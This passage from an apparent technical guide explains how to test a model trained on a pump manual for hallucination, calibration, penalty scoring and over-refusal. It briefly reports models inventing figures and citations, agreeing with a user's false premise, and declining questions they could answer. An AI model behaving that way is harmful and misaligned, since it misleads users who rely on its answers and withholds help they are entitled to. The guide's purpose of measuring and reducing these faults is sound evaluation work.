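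Preference training, which teaches a model to produce the replies that people rate highly, can have the same fault. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so this training can reward a model for fluently making up an answer rather than admitting that it doesn't know.

The incentive also affects anyone choosing between two versions of a model trained on pump manuals. Suppose the first answers 55 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 45, while the second answers 58 correctly and invents figures for the remaining 42. Someone comparing only accuracy would choose the second.

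### Near-miss and false-premise questions

The test plan described earlier contains only questions that have answers. To measure the habit of answering, a tester needs questions that resemble the training pairs but which the model should decline or correct:

| Question | Good response | Typical bad response |
|---|---|---|
| What is the maximum inlet pressure of the Tarn P5? | It has no figure for the P5. | 6 bar |
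| What is the maximum outlet pressure of the Tarn P4? | It knows only the inlet limit. | 6 bar |
| How often does the Tarn P4's filter need cleaning? | It has no information about a filter. | Every 500 operating hours |
| Why does the Tarn P4 have a rubber seal? | The seal is fluorocarbon, because the coolant attacks rubber. | Rubber is flexible and cheap. |

The first three questions are near misses, each with one changed detail that takes it outside the training material. The last has a false premise, which the model has to correct instead of answering. This also tests the trained fact. A model that corrects the premise has clearly learned the fact, but one that accepts it may know the fact and still agree with the user, so it helps to ask the direct question too.

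A model that declines every question would get a perfect score on the near misses, so each near miss needs a matching question that the model should answer. The tester should also ask the model the same questions before the specialist training, because it may already be guessing then. Instructions in the prompt don't reliably prevent guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a researcher's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

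### Calibration

A model that is sometimes wrong is much safer if it is less confident in its wrong answers. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. To measure it, the tester needs a confidence score for every answer. The tester can ask the model for a score, or ask the same question 20 times and use the share of attempts that give the most common answer.

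The usual measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group × |confidence − accuracy|)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about pumps. It is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 42 (70%) are right. It is 60% confident in the other 40, of which 20 (50%) are right. The calibration error is:

0.6 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16

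The model's confidence differs from its accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points. Its confidence is too high in both groups, so it is overconfident by 16 points overall. Some of this gap is due to chance, because the share of right answers in each group varies randomly. On a test this small, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average gap of about 4 points.

A model's confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If the model gave every answer a confidence of 62%, which is its overall accuracy, the error would be zero, but a mechanic couldn't tell which answers to check. The tester should also test whether answers with higher confidence are right more often.

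Models seem to have some information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. This may not hold when they write free-text answers about a manual they have just learned.

Asking the model the same question about the Tarn P5 several times can show that it is guessing, because its answers may vary. But if the model has learned a false question-answer pair well, it will answer 1,080 hours every time, so repetition won't reveal the error. The calibration test will catch that error only if somebody has checked the answer key independently.

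### Scoring with a penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each test question how confident it must be. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives a penalty of 9. For 75%, the formula gives 3, although the figure in the paper is 2.

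The calibration example shows what the penalties do. The model could answer all 100 questions, answer only the 60 where its confidence is 90%, or decline them all:

| Approach | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 62 | 24 | −52 |
| Answer the confident 60 | 42 | 24 | −12 |
| Decline all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty for wrong answers can't produce sensible abstention if the model's confidence is wrong. Without a penalty, guessing scores much better than abstaining. With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. On the questions where its confidence is 90%, it is right only 70% of the time, so it would score better by abstaining.

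### Teaching a model to decline

The simplest remedy is to add pairs whose answer is "I don't know", but these pairs need careful selection. When Kang and colleagues placed these labels at random, their third trivia model was as likely to decline a question it could have answered as one it couldn't.

The labels are harder to choose for a pump manual. Kang and colleagues could teach their model to decline everything unfamiliar, but almost every fact in the Tarn P4 manual is unfamiliar too, and the engineer wants the model to learn those facts. The "I don't know" pairs therefore have to cover things outside the documents, such as the Tarn P5 and the filter. The P4 and the P5 are equally unfamiliar to the model before training, and little besides the name distinguishes the questions it should answer from those it should decline. It may decline questions about both until it has learned the P4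 facts well.

The price of abstention training is over-refusal, which means declining questions that the model could have answered correctly. To measure it, the tester can compare the same questions before and after the "I don't know" pairs are added. These results are invented:

| Result | Without "I don't know" pairs | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Trained facts: right | 60 | 50 |
| Trained facts: wrong | 66 | 42 |
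| Trained facts: declined | 0 | 34 |
| Near misses: invented answer | 51 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

If the model also answered those 50 questions correctly before, it now declines 10 of the 60 it could answer, an over-refusal rate of about 17%. It also gives 24 fewer wrong answers about trained facts and 39 fewer about things it never learned. This trade-off is worthwhile for questions about pressure limits, but perhaps not for a quiz.

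The over-refusal rate depends on the confidence threshold, so no single rate applies to every model. If the model in the calibration example declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 75%, it would avoid 20 wrong answers but lose 20 of its 62 right ones, an over-refusal rate of 32%. Its accuracy would rise only from 62% on all questions to 70% on those it still answered.

In reinforcement learning, the rewards determine how confident a model should be before it answers. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed at unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also scored −3, but declined them when it scored 0. With the second set of rewards, answering has a better expected score than declining only if 2p − 3(1 − p) is above zero, where p is the chance of being right, so the model should answer only when p is above 60%. A perfectly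 calibrated model would therefore decline questions it had a 50% chance of answering correctly, so some over-refusal is part of the design.

Refusals learned earlier can also persist. Slocum and colleagues asked a model about supposed events after the end of its original training data. Before further training, it declined to answer half the time, on the grounds that the events were too recent. After training on documents about those events, it still declined 20% of the time. A model trained on a new manual might likewise respond that it has no information about a pump the manual describes.

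### Hedges, sources and retrieval

When sources disagree, the training answer should report what each one says rather than decline to answer. If the 2024 edition of the Tarn P4 manual gives an interval of 1,800 operating hours and the 2026 edition gives 1,500, the answer should state both figures with their editions. Training on two separate pairs with different answers would only divide the probability between them. Answers that include both figures are longer and harder to mark, and a model that sees many hedged answers may start hedging about facts on which every source agrees, so it makes sense to hedge only where the documents conflict.

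Naming the source in the answer, such as "according to the 2026 manual", gives the user something to check. But the model also generates the citation from its parameters, so the citation can be as false as the claim it supports. When Cao and colleagues asked models with an implanted false position for evidence, one cited a 2019 article in *The Guardian* to support its claim about Donald Trump and abortion. Much of the evidence the models gave was fabricated. A citation is useful only if a person or software looks it up, and a convincing false citation may be worse than no citation at all.

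Retrieval can do that checking. The model answers from its parameters, and the software then searches the manuals for a passage on the same point. If the passage contradicts the answer, the user sees the passage instead. This would catch the false interval of 1,080 hours if the mistake was in the question-answer pair and not in the manual. Retrieval brings back the delay and the second system that training was meant to avoid, but an operator could limit it to figures where a mistake is dangerous or expensive.

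Near misses can also mislead the check. A search for the Tarn P5's inlet pressure will probably return the Tarn P4 page, which has nearly the same wording and seems to confirm the wrong answer. The software should accept only passages that contain the exact product name, and decline to answer if it finds none. Kalai and colleagues point out that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. Testers should therefore put the near-miss questions to the complete system, with retrieval switched on.
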